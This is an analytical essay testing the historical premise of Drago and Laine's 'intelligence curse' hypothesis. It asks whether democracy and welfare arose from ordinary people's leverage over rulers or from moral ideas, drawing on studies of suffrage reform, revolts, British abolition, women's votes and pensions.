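# Did democracy come from workers' leverage or from ideas? An objection to the intelligence curse

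## What does the intelligence curse claim, and where does it depend on history?

The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that once artificial intelligence can do ordinary people's work, states and companies will lose their incentives to invest in people, and people will lose the means to make them do so. The fullest statement of it is *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published online in April 2025.

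Most of the series concerns the future, but part of the case is historical. Drago and Laine think that states came to care about their citizens largely because they needed them. A rival explanation is that people won the vote and the welfare state partly because enough others came to believe they had a right to both. If this is even partly true, something besides the demand for labor has helped sustain democracy, and it might continue to do so after that demand is gone.

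Leverage is the ability to make a ruler worse off by withholding work, taxes or military service, or by revolting. The leverage account is that rulers granted votes and welfare mainly because ordinary people had leverage over them. The ideas account is that ideology, norms and moral argument were causes in their own right.

### The series and its mechanism

The series grew out of two posts. On 28 December 2024, Laine published "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition". Drago and Laine use OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Laine argued that such systems would make capital matter more and people less, and so give society less reason to care about people. In January 2025, Drago published *The Intelligence Curse*, a post with the same title as the later series, to name the phenomenon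 Laine had described and build the evidence for it. He adapted the name from the resource curse, the disputed tendency of states rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens. Drago has since marked the post as out of date and directs readers to the series, where a revised version of Laine's essay is the third chapter.

The mechanism starts inside companies. Drago and Laine assume labor-replacing AI, meaning AI that does most useful work better or more cheaply than people. They expect large white-collar firms to stop hiring at entry level, then reduce their junior staff, then their managers. This requires no ill will toward workers, because a firm that keeps its people loses business to a competitor that does not. They allow that regulation, unions or skepticism among managers could slow the process.

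As wages shrink, governments collect less tax on them and turn to taxing the companies that build and use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under Drago and Laine's test, the curse is taking hold when ordinary states begin to resemble oil producers, with a large share of their revenue coming from a source other than people's work.

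Then investing in people stops bringing a return. A government that relies on income tax recovers its spending on schools years later, when the pupils earn wages. An employer pays a good salary to get good work. If people no longer do the work, neither expense is worthwhile. A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine agree, but say that nobody with money will have an incentive to fund the schools. A government might try to tax the AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, but it would risk falling behind rival states that put the same money into more AI.

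Finally, people lose the means to object. They have no work to withhold, and they matter little as customers because companies can sell to one another, to governments and to the very rich. "The Intelligence Curse" also predicts that revolt will become harder, because AI will let a state spot nearly all major threats to its power and cheap autonomous drones will make armed uprisings hopeless. At best, it argues, most people would live on charity.

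### Two reasons to care, and where voting fits

Drago and Laine say that governments and companies never cared about people "out of the goodness of their heart", but for two other reasons. People offer a return on investment, usually as taxes or profits. They also affect a powerful actor's ability to keep its power, whether by voting or by credibly threatening the regime.

Voting belongs to the reason about keeping power, because a politician who neglects enough voters can lose office, even if those voters are too ill to work and have never paid income tax. AI that does everybody's job removes the return on investment, and surveillance and drones may remove the fear of revolt, but neither directly affects the vote. So even in Drago and Laine's own account, labor is not people's only source of leverage. To get from mass unemployment to mass powerlessness, they need a further claim about what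 secures the vote.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues in its chapter on the social contract that citizens whose needs go unmet can remove their leaders, because "the leaders cannot have an economy or a military without the people". On this view, the vote has force only as long as people's economic and military weight backs it. That is a claim about how democracies work now, and a natural way to check it is to look at how ordinary people got the vote and what has happened to it since.

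### The three causes that Drago and Laine list

Drago and Laine do not pretend that need explains everything. Over the past few centuries, they write, states have shifted a long way towards caring about people, and they list three causes:

1. Moral and political changes that followed from the Enlightenment, in particular the growing weight of liberalism and individualism.
2. Affluence and technology. Most pre-industrial societies were so poor that serious help for the poor would have bankrupted them, and many kinds of help, effective medicine among them, did not exist.
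3. Incentives for states to care about freedom, prosperity and education.

Drago and Laine use "incentives" to mean whatever a state should do to compete with other states or to increase its own power. Laine argues in the original post, which Drago quotes at length, that since the industrial revolution a strong state has needed efficient markets, schools that turn out skilled workers, and a middle class with money to spend. Under feudalism, Laine writes, the winning strategy was to put an extractive upper class over a population of illiterate peasants and to spend much of the proceeds on war.

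They then ask how durable each cause is. They argue that AI will help a great deal with affluence and technology but will remove the incentives, which they think other people underrate. They say only that AI will have "some complicated effect" on the moral and political changes.

Drago and Laine already accept that moral and political ideas helped bring about the modern state's concern for its people, and they put those ideas first in their own list. Later they grant again that the Enlightenment mattered, but add that material incentives "greatly boosted" the drift towards liberal democracy. An objector can reply that boosting something is less than causing it, and that the forecast that the whole arrangement will unravel when the incentives go depends on the incentives having caused it. The dispute is over how much ideas contributed, and how much they would still contribute without the incentives.

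Elsewhere, the series touches on the complicated effect twice. Drago and Laine suggest that AI could write so many ideologies that no human thinker would be able to stand out. They also remark that the feudal underclass mostly accepted its place because of cultural expectations, and that a future underclass would do the same. If they are right, AI could damage the ideas as well as the incentives. But these are asides, and the main argument does not depend on them.

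### The argument as a list of premises

Drago and Laine made their argument in essays rather than as a formal proof, so any numbered version of it is a reconstruction. This one lists separately the claims that could be wrong independently of each other.

1. AI comes to do most economically and militarily useful work better or more cheaply than people do.
2. States and companies then draw their income and strength from AI and its owners, and hardly at all from people's work.
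3. States came to educate, protect and enfranchise ordinary people mainly because they needed them. *(This is the premise under attack.)*
4. What the need for people brought about will not long outlast the need, unless someone deliberately puts another support under it.
5. Therefore, by default, states and companies stop investing in ordinary people, who can no longer make them do so.

The intelligence curse is a claim about what will happen by default. Drago and Laine deny that the outcome is inevitable, and much of the series is about how to avoid it.

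The historical objection does not challenge the premises about AI and revenue, which are forecasts. The series supports them with benchmark scores from early 2025, which do not show what AI can do now. On how far the economy has already moved, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites the contribution of AI-related investment to growth in the United States, but warns that this does not cleanly measure what AI itself produces. The essay stresses that the figures do not show that workers have become economically irrelevant. They do point towards an economy in which more of the valuable activity depends on owning computing power, models and energy supply than on employing large numbers of people.

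The claim that states widened rights because they needed people comes in several strengths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others on how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, argues for a mild form. It holds that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states an incentive to fund schools and extend political rights, which leaves room for other causes. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, went further in January 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. He said that Western states have treated people well for two or three hundred years because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". In the written introduction to that episode, his interviewer Rob Wiblin summarizes Duvenaud's view as rejecting the ideas account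 outright, with democracy a result of competitive pressure that "wasn't the result of moral enlightenment". Drago and Laine, who list three causes, fall somewhere between the paper and the podcast.

The idea of need also covers two different mechanisms. One is bargaining, in which people threaten to withhold something and a ruler gives way. The other is selection by competition, in which states that educate and empower their citizens grow richer and fight better, and the rest copy them or lose ground. Competition requires no threat from below. A king with perfectly docile subjects might still build schools because the neighboring king had. Drago and Laine rely on both mechanisms, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

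### What began it and what keeps it going

The intelligence curse includes a claim about why states widened rights and a claim that those gains will not outlast the need for workers. Either could be true without the other. A right may begin as a concession to dangerous strikers and last because the grandchildren of both strikers and employers think it obviously just. It is also possible for a right to begin in sincere moral conviction but last only because it turns out to be good for business. If democracy's history followed this second pattern, the ideas account could be entirely correct about the past and still give no reason to expect democracy to last once workers are no longer needed.

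An exchange about pensioners shows how the slide happens. In a 2025 interview, Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute pointed out to Drago that retired people produce little and draw on everyone else's resources, yet society protects them. He asked why the same protection couldn't cover everybody. Drago replied that pensioners have worked for forty years and paid into the system. He added that the United States treats retired people far better than it did before the New Deal, the reforms of the 1930s, which he connected with mass unrest and with workers using their bargaining power. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution re-released the interview as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*.

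The part about the New Deal addresses origins, but Docker had asked about persistence. The part about forty years of work is more interesting. Work already done gives no leverage, since a retired welder cannot take back the welds. If past work protects pensioners now, that is largely because others think they have earned their keep, which is a norm. Drago could fairly reply that today's workers do have leverage and defend pensions because they expect to draw them, and that a society in which nobody works would have no such defenders. The example doesn't clearly support either side, but it shows that people can remain protected for decades after they stop being economically useful.

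In a post he has since marked out of date, Drago expected the outcome to be locked in within one to five years after AI that beats people at most economic activity becomes widely available. The series describes a slower process, in which incentives shape societies "in the long run" and culture and institutions have a great deal of inertia. Even if that inertia matters little over three centuries, it may matter a lot over five years, particularly if people use that time to build sturdier protections.

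### The objection at its strongest

A careful objector grants that workers and soldiers had leverage and that rulers noticed, but points out that rulers have always needed people. A feudal lord depended on his peasants' labor at least as completely as a modern treasury depends on wage earners, yet the peasants got no vote. Laine's own contrast between feudal and industrial states illustrates this. So being needed cannot by itself have produced democracy. Defenders of the leverage account can answer that the kind of need changed, since an industrial economy needs educated and willing workers, whom a lord could not produce by force. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim narrower and easier to test against particular dates and countries.

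The objector argues that leverage can explain why a ruler had to concede something, but not, by itself, why the concession was an equal vote, when higher wages, bribes to the ringleaders or a few regiments might have kept the peace. Nor does it explain why the vote reached people who posed no threat. On this view, beliefs about who counts as a full member of society helped decide both. Those beliefs are now part of constitutions, courts, parties and the consciences of officials, all of which are distinct from demand for labor. If beliefs had an independent effect in the past, a forecast based only on incentives omits one of the causes, and the collapse that Drago and Laine expect by default becomes one possibility among others.

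The objection succeeds only if the ideas are not themselves a by-product of need. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse raises this difficulty in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, a commentary on the intelligence curse. He draws on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a more complex division of labor makes each person more valuable to the whole, and that such societies therefore come to treat individual rights as nearly sacred. If Durkheim was right, people do revere rights and act on that reverence, but it grew out of mutual dependence and could fade with it. The objector therefore needs cases in which people gained rights without becoming more needed.

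No prominent critic seems to have published this objection at length as a reply to Drago and Laine. Antoine Vergne's critique, *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, is about the remedies. He thinks that voting and representative bodies cannot adapt well enough to resist the curse, and he proposes standing citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot. Parts of the historical objection appear in readers' comments under the original posts. Some say that the people who run large organizations do have some goodness in them. One says that closing a school is much harder than never having built it, which is an argument about the persistence of institutions. The rest of the objection has to come from historians, economists and political scientists who studied the franchise and the welfare state for other reasons, most of them well before anyone worried about AI.

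## Did rulers grant the vote because they needed workers and soldiers?

Ordinary people have had four levers over their rulers:

- Work: they can strike, slow down or leave.
- Taxes: they can refuse to pay, hide their income or move it abroad.
- Military service: they can dodge the draft, desert or fight badly.
- Revolt: they can riot, seize the capital or overthrow the government.

Labor-replacing AI would weaken the leverage people get from work, taxes and military service, because all three depend on people doing something that a state or an employer wants done. People can revolt without jobs, and they would have more time to do it. It therefore matters which source of leverage won the vote. If it was work, mass unemployment would remove what secured democracy. If it was revolt, people without jobs would keep their leverage until the state could use machines to put down an uprising.

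### Why an elite would give power away

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson built the best-known formal version of the leverage account, which centers on revolt. They wanted to know why a rich elite would share power with a poor majority that was likely to tax it.

In their model, the poor usually cannot organize a revolt, and the elite pay them nothing. Occasionally a recession or a lost war makes revolt possible. The elite can then offer money, but everyone knows that the payments will stop when the danger passes, so the poor have no reason to trust the offer. Giving the poor the vote solves this commitment problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolt.

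In an example with invented numbers, a country earns 100 per period, of which the poor get 40. People value income in the next period at 90% of income now, so a steady income is worth ten times its amount per period. Transfers can raise the poor's income to at most 75, because heavier taxes would drive business out of the tax collector's reach. A revolt always succeeds when conditions allow it, but it destroys 30 of the country's income and leaves the poor with the other 70. Conditions allow a revolt now, and there is a 20% chance that they will in each later period.

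| What the poor get | Income per period | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| A successful revolt | 70, forever | 700 |
| Transfers whenever revolt is possible | 75 now; later 75 with chance 0.2, otherwise 40 | 498 |
| The vote | 75, forever | 750 |

With transfers, the poor get 75 now and can expect 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 40 = 47 in each later period. Those later periods are worth 9 × 47 = 423 today, which brings the total to 498. That is well short of 700, so the poor would revolt even if the elite offered all they could. The vote is worth 750, so the poor accept it. The elite prefer it too, because they keep 25 a period under democracy and lose everything in a revolution.

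The vote is worth 750 only if the elite cannot cancel it in the next quiet period. If they could, it would be worth 498, the same as the transfers. Acemoglu and Robinson assume the elite cannot, because people are harder to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. This is a strong assumption, since by their own account new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million Frenchmen, soon after France had introduced universal male suffrage.

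More leverage does not always bring more democracy. Suppose the poor are so well organized that they can revolt in nine periods out of ten. Transfers are then worth 75 + 9 × 71.5, or about 719, to them, which is more than they would get from a revolt. Because the poor know that the elite will have to pay nearly all the time, the elite can prevent a revolt without granting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state while Britain and France extended the franchise. The political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, thinks that Germany fits the model badly. He points out that Germany introduced a broad male franchise at unification, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that this franchise was ineffective. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert's finding that Bismarck's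 insurance programs redistributed very little.

The elite can also avoid granting democracy if revolts tend to fail. If a revolt succeeds only one time in four, and failure leaves the poor with the 400 they already have, attempting one is worth 0.25 × 700 + 0.75 × 400 = 475. Temporary transfers, worth up to 498, are then enough to prevent it. If revolts never succeed, attempting one is worth 400, so the elite need not pay the poor anything.

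Acemoglu and Robinson cite Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as evidence. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need and was largely hostile. In 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament passed an act that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's conservatives gave way in 1918, amid mass protests at home and revolution in Russia and Germany.

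They also argue that the timing is wrong for Enlightenment ideas to have been the main cause, though they grant that changed values mostly explain votes for women. The writings of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet the elites of Sweden and Germany held out much longer than those of Britain and France. This is good evidence that the ideas were not enough by themselves, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, since an idea can circulate for decades and still determine what a crowd asks for when a crisis comes. In the model, the crowd wants the vote only as a way to get income, but the vote turned out to be an unreliable way to get it. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy has no uniform effect on inequality, and that in some conditions inequality tends to rise afterward. People who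 risked their lives for the vote may therefore have wanted something besides income.

### Did fear of revolt bring reform?

Historians can find a frightened minister before almost any reform, so individual examples prove little. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a measure of fear that did not depend on what politicians said. The 1848 uprising in Paris, for example, gave kings elsewhere new reason to think that they might be overthrown too, whatever was happening at home.

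Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 biggest in their main tests. They compared these with voting rights in 12 Western European countries, controlling for income, schooling, urbanization, population and war. One more revolution abroad was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and around 30 points in the long run. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform that year. The effect was larger in countries closer to the revolution.

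Revolutions spread ideas as well as fear to other countries, so it is hard to tell which of the two led rulers to extend the vote. Aidt and Jensen tried to separate them by counting how many people on a list of about 370 influential European liberals and radicals lived in each country, and how many lived in exile from it. Neither number had a statistically significant effect on the franchise, and the effect of revolutions remained. But the number of famous liberals in a country is a poor guide to what its dockers or junior officials believed, and news of a revolution next door could change those beliefs within weeks. Aidt and Jensen allow that "Enlightenment might have been part of the story".

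*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) comes closer to measuring the fear of revolution, using riots in England. From August 1830 to the following spring, farm laborers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across the south and east of the country, often after sending threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing. Most of these Swing riots took place between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of the riots and counted how many took place within ten kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies.

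Each additional riot nearby raised the share of a constituency's seats that went to the pro-reform Whigs and Radicals by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect. The riots were not associated with the results of the 1830 election, as they would have been if they had simply broken out where people already favored reform. On average, the reformers' share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of that rise to the riots in their basic estimate, though their figures imply closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give larger estimates, up to the whole rise.

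The rioters don't fit well with the idea that workers won the vote because the economy needed them. They were landless laborers who were losing their winter work to the machines they smashed. They had less and less labor to withhold, and frightened voters with arson instead. Their riots helped to widen the franchise, but they didn't gain the vote themselves. Troops put the riots down, and the 1832 Act enfranchised householders and tenants with enough property, which raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%.

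Fear was one of several influences on Parliament in 1831. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines how members of the House of Commons voted on the reform bill that March. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role, and some members backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but rural unrest did not. So the laborers' riots may have swayed nearby voters but not the politicians already in Parliament. The bill passed by 302 votes to 301, so any of these influences could have been decisive.

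Przeworski uses much broader data, covering suffrage around the world since the first representative institutions. He concludes that the poorer classes fought for the vote and that elites extended it to them in response to revolutionary threats. His evidence on threats consists largely of riots and strikes, mostly from after the First World War. Aidt and Jensen note that he mainly compares threats and reforms two variables at a time, to keep as many cases as possible. This makes it harder to rule out a common cause, such as an economic crisis or the spread of socialist ideas. His later paper, *Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections* (2010), found that countries also tended to adopt the secret ballot under revolutionary threat from the lower classes. The secret ballot mattered because a landlord could watch how his tenants voted when voting was public.

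Together, these studies provide good evidence that fear of revolt helped bring about reform, especially in nineteenth-century Europe, but much weaker evidence that demand for labor did.

### Soldiers and taxpayers

Most European countries that adopted universal suffrage did so around a major war. According to von Knebel's (2026) literature review in *Tearing at the Seams?*, the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni explain this as a bargain. Rulers needed men to risk their lives, but a promise to reward them after the war was hard to believe. Granting the vote made the promise believable, for the same reason as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

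The statistical support is mixed. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war was associated with a rise of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but did not help to explain when countries passed major reforms. Przeworski tested the bargain more directly. If rulers used the vote to recruit soldiers, they should have extended it just before expanding their armies, but he found no tendency for them to do so. The current size of the army also made no difference to whether they extended the vote.

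War can also bring democracy by weakening the state. In Germany in 1918, with army units in revolt and the economy collapsing, the old elite accepted democracy to avoid something worse. The soldiers had leverage, but it came from their revolt, after the state had already armed them.

Governments can also raise mass armies through nationalism and fear, and many have done so without sharing power. Prussia conscripted its men while weighting their votes by how much tax they paid. Tsarist Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship when it sent tens of millions of people to fight in the Second World War.

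Von Knebel reports a similar argument about taxes, that wars were expensive and citizens asked for the vote in return for paying. There is less evidence for this argument, because none of the tests of revolt or military service isolates the effect of taxes. Withholding taxes also gives leverage mostly to people with something to tax, so the laborers of 1830 could hardly have brought down a government that way.

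### Needed, but without leverage

A plantation owner needs enslaved workers. But to have leverage, people must also be able to withhold what the powerful need.

Colonial Virginia depended on the labor of both white settlers and enslaved Africans, but only white men got the vote. *On the Economic Origins of Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2007) traces American democracy partly to the assembly that the Virginia Company conceded in 1619, which effectively gave the vote to all adult white men. Most of the settlers were illiterate laborers under contract, and the company was desperate to stop them from leaving. Later that summer, a ship brought the first recorded Africans to the colony in bondage. Over the following century, Virginia's planters came to depend on enslaved people's work and used law and violence to keep them from leaving.

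Scarce labor can even make coercion worse. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers can set up their own farms, so landowners who want to live off other people's labor have to force them to stay. He had in mind Russia, where peasants became serfs as the state expanded into thinly settled land. In a 2011 model of labor coercion, Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed that scarcity has two opposing effects. It makes each worker's output more valuable, which gives an employer more reason to use force, but it can also give workers better options elsewhere, which makes force less worthwhile. If workers have nowhere else to go, scarcity only increases the employer's reason to use force.

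Industry's need for educated and willing workers doesn't explain who made concessions to whom. As von Knebel notes, spending on schools can take decades to pay off, and the gains are spread so widely that any one factory owner sees little of them. An employer who wanted quick returns had better investments to make. Selection by competition avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to act for the sake of those gains, but it also doesn't involve a bargain.

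If being needed did not win people the vote, they may keep it when they are no longer needed, which would weaken the case for the intelligence curse. But workers who did have leverage had it because somebody wanted their work and they were free to refuse it, so they would lose that leverage if nobody wanted their work.

### Running the argument forward

The incentives that led elites to accept democracy can also reverse. Industrial elites had less to lose from democracy than landlords did. A new majority can divide an estate into farms but can't divide a car factory the same way, and the factory's owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also benefited from policies that poor voters wanted, such as free schools. And they had more to fear from refusing democracy, because workers lived close together in cities and many had served in mass armies.

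Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force. Most people would depend on welfare payments and so would have a strong reason to vote for heavy redistribution. The owners of the machines would get neither skilled workers nor growth in return. Automated policing could also make revolt hopeless.

How much the last step matters depends on the cost of repression. In Aidt and Jensen's model, the elite weigh this cost against what they would lose under democracy. In the invented example, democracy cuts the elite's income from 60 a period to 25, a loss worth 350 today. The elite extend the franchise if a crackdown costs more than 350, but repress if machines bring the cost below that. The model leaves out transfers, which would give the elite a third choice. Aidt and Jensen also find that revolutions abroad did less to widen the franchise in more unequal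 countries, which suggests that inequality makes elites more resistant to reform. If automation raises inequality, it could make democracy more costly to the elite while making repression cheaper.

This account leaves out culture, and elite incentives alone cannot explain many historical cases. It has no place for a colonel who refuses to fire on a crowd because he thinks it would be wrong. The framework assumes that such motives can be left out, and no test of it has shown that assumption to be true.

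Von Knebel reaches a similar forecast after reviewing the research on democratization. He gives three main reasons why elites shared power: economic growth that reduced inequality, the need for soldiers, and the need for educated workers. He therefore attributes the rise of democracy more to the "needs and preferences of elites" than to progress toward justice, and he expects automation to weaken all three reasons.

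Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson, von Knebel thinks it unlikely that elites' fear of losing power in a revolt was the main driver of democratization, largely because countries where many citizens own guns are no more likely to be democratic. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat that rulers faced in 1848 or 1918, which came mostly from crowds, strikes and mutinous troops. Von Knebel also suggests that revolt could remain a threat after automation, because autonomous weapons might spread well beyond governments, although they would then reach dangerous groups too.

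The review cannot settle whether ideas mattered. It deals mainly with transitions that a regime's own leaders started or helped along, where elite calculation is easiest to find, and leaves out those that came from revolution. Von Knebel compares elite interests with one another but does not test moral or political conviction as a rival cause.

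## Did ideas and moral argument do work of their own?

Ministers' speeches for reform prove little about why it happened, whether they express principle or fear. Better evidence would come from cases where moral argument favored one policy and rulers' material interests favored another, as in Britain's campaign against the slave trade. It would also come from cases where people gained rights although they had little power to punish rulers for refusing. Votes for women and support for people who will never work again come close to this.

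### Abolition against British interests

In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already declining and that abolition suited British capitalism. If so, Parliament acted on its conscience only once abolition would cost the British economy little. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade.

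The trade figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising, according to the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape. Their *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) calls Williams's thesis of decline discredited. That is a little too strong, since David Beck Ryden argued in 2009 that a glut of sugar had hurt the planters by 1807 and made a ban easier to pass. But a glut can't explain why Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades.

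Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. Only 0.05 points of the British figure went on ships, courts and diplomacy. Most of the rest was business Britain gave up, chiefly the slave trade itself (0.55 points) and exports to the West Indies (0.54). The listed items add up to 1.95 points, and match the total only without lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with goods sold to slave traders.

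Estimates of lost business depend on guesses about how the trade would have grown, and voters rarely notice exports that never happened, but other sacrifices were plain at the time. In 1833 Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners, which people expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly of disease. Anti-slavery patrols took up over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). In Sheffield, 769 cutlers had petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, even though they said they expected abolition to reduce their sales to Africa.

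Disapproval of slavery was not enough to bring any of this about. Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but there was no serious constituency for acting against it until the 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, stresses this gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. Kaufmann and Pape think religion led people to act. The movement's core members were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and suffered legal penalties for it. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption that oppressed them at home, and they feared God would punish England for it. Many Britons took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign that the punishment had begun.

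These ideas were sincere and had large effects, but they needed help from interests. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition. In 1791–92 some 390,000 people signed petitions, more than had voted in that Parliament's election. Conservatives eventually saw abolition as a way to look responsive without widening the franchise. After the 1832 reform, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that this distribution of power at home mattered most to what Britain did. The sacrifice also had limits, as Parliament stopped protecting free-grown sugar from slave-grown competition in 1846.

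So leverage did matter, but much of it belonged to people other than those who benefited. Enslaved people did have some. A large revolt began in Jamaica in December 1831, and the next year the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned the Commons that keeping slavery would bring civil war in the colonies. Leverage therefore plausibly explains the emancipation of 1833, but it explains the 1807 ban on the slave trade less convincingly, because that ban chiefly protected people still in Africa, who could not threaten anyone in London.

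Abolition is also some evidence against the possibility, which Woodhouse took from Durkheim, that respect for rights is a by-product of mutual dependence. Economic change did enlarge the urban middle class from which the Dissenters came, but Britain's economy depended on slave labour, which was a reason to keep people enslaved.

British abolition doesn't show that ideas alone can win power for the powerless. It brought the people it freed neither votes nor welfare, and the compensation went to their owners. Spreading the norm against slavery abroad also took more than persuasion. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing network of treaties, backed by military force, through which states came to condemn slavery as a "crime against humanity". If labor-replacing AI left most people without leverage, helping them as abolition helped the enslaved would require those who still had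 leverage to care as much as the Dissenters did.

### Votes for women

Even Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for women mostly to changed values. For thousands of years before they won the vote, women had done much of the work that every economy relied on. British suffragettes smashed windows and burned buildings before the First World War, but the government still refused them the vote.

The best-known evidence for a norm is a 1997 study by the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who examined when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. Over the century, the timing came to depend less on conditions inside a country and more on its links to other countries and their example. Ramirez and his colleagues infer that people everywhere had come to see women's suffrage as part of being a modern state. Most new states after 1945 adopted it at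 once, often without a long domestic campaign.

One weakness is that a dictator who can't lose an election can let women vote without risking his power, and may gain some respectability abroad. The spread of these laws therefore shows that governments wanted to be seen following the norm, but not that they believed in it.

Switzerland is a better test, because male voters there had to approve women's suffrage. In a 1959 national referendum, two-thirds of the men who voted refused women the federal vote. In 1971 about two-thirds approved it, with no war or revolution in between. More Swiss women took paid jobs in the 1960s, which may have helped, but they had no new way to punish men for refusing. By then Switzerland stood out among its neighbors for excluding women, and the government's plan to join the European human rights convention while still doing so had caused an outcry.

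The political scientist Dawn Teele gives more weight to interests. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), on Britain, France and the United States, she argues that politicians enfranchised women when they faced close competition and expected to gain from women's votes. She adds that organized suffragists could both pressure politicians and ally with them. Politicians who expected to lose from women's votes had reason to oppose suffrage. The French Senate repeatedly blocked it between the wars, largely because the Radicals feared that women would vote as their priests advised.

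Teele's account explains the timing of women's suffrage well, unlike accounts based on the spread of a norm. Egalitarian ideas were common in France, yet French women didn't get the vote until 1944. But party competition doesn't explain who counts as a possible voter. A party short of votes could propose enfranchising twelve-year-olds, and none does. Suffragists had to make votes for women a serious possibility before politicians could calculate whether they would gain from supporting them.

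The argument that women got the vote when the state needed their labor for war comes closest to the intelligence curse. Many countries enfranchised women around 1918, and H. H. Asquith, the former British prime minister and a longtime opponent of women's suffrage, cited their war service when he changed his mind. Yet the 1918 Act gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property test, directly or through their husbands, which excluded most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. French women had also worked in the factories but did not get the vote after the war. The Netherlands and Sweden, which stayed neutral, gave women the vote in 1919, and New Zealand had done so in 1893 without a war to prompt it. Asquith's argument was also largely a moral one, that women had earned the vote by what they had already done.

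Education offers a subtler material explanation. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt argued in 2009 that as education became more valuable, men had more reason to want legal rights for other men's wives, because those rights protected their own daughters and improved the schooling of their children's future spouses. Their model is about property and family law, which mostly changed before women got the vote. If the model is right, industry's need for skills helped lead to women's suffrage, even though it was not the immediate cause.

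### People who will never work again

English parishes had a legal duty to support the old and infirm from 1601, more than three centuries before universal suffrage. For much of the nineteenth century, anyone who accepted this relief lost the right to vote. The help was often harsh, and propertied ratepayers had reason to fear beggars and disorder. But that fear does not easily explain support for people such as bedridden widows, who posed little threat.

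Modern pensions are harder to interpret because old people vote in large numbers. Their children vote too, and would otherwise have to support them. Working people also expect to grow old, so a pension is partly insurance for themselves. These interests could sustain pensions without any moral conviction.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that votes don't fully explain why governments pay pensions. When Britain introduced a tax-funded pension in 1908, most of the first recipients were women, who could not vote for Parliament. And in 2004 the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spent about as much on pensions as dictatorships with similar incomes and age structures. But dictators may pay pensions to keep the workforce content or to free jobs for younger men, rather than out of kindness.

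The British pension of 1908 also excluded people who had habitually failed to work when they could. The norm behind it was that a lifetime of labor deserved a reward. Drago gave the same reason for the protection of American pensioners. That norm would be of little use to a generation that had never had jobs.

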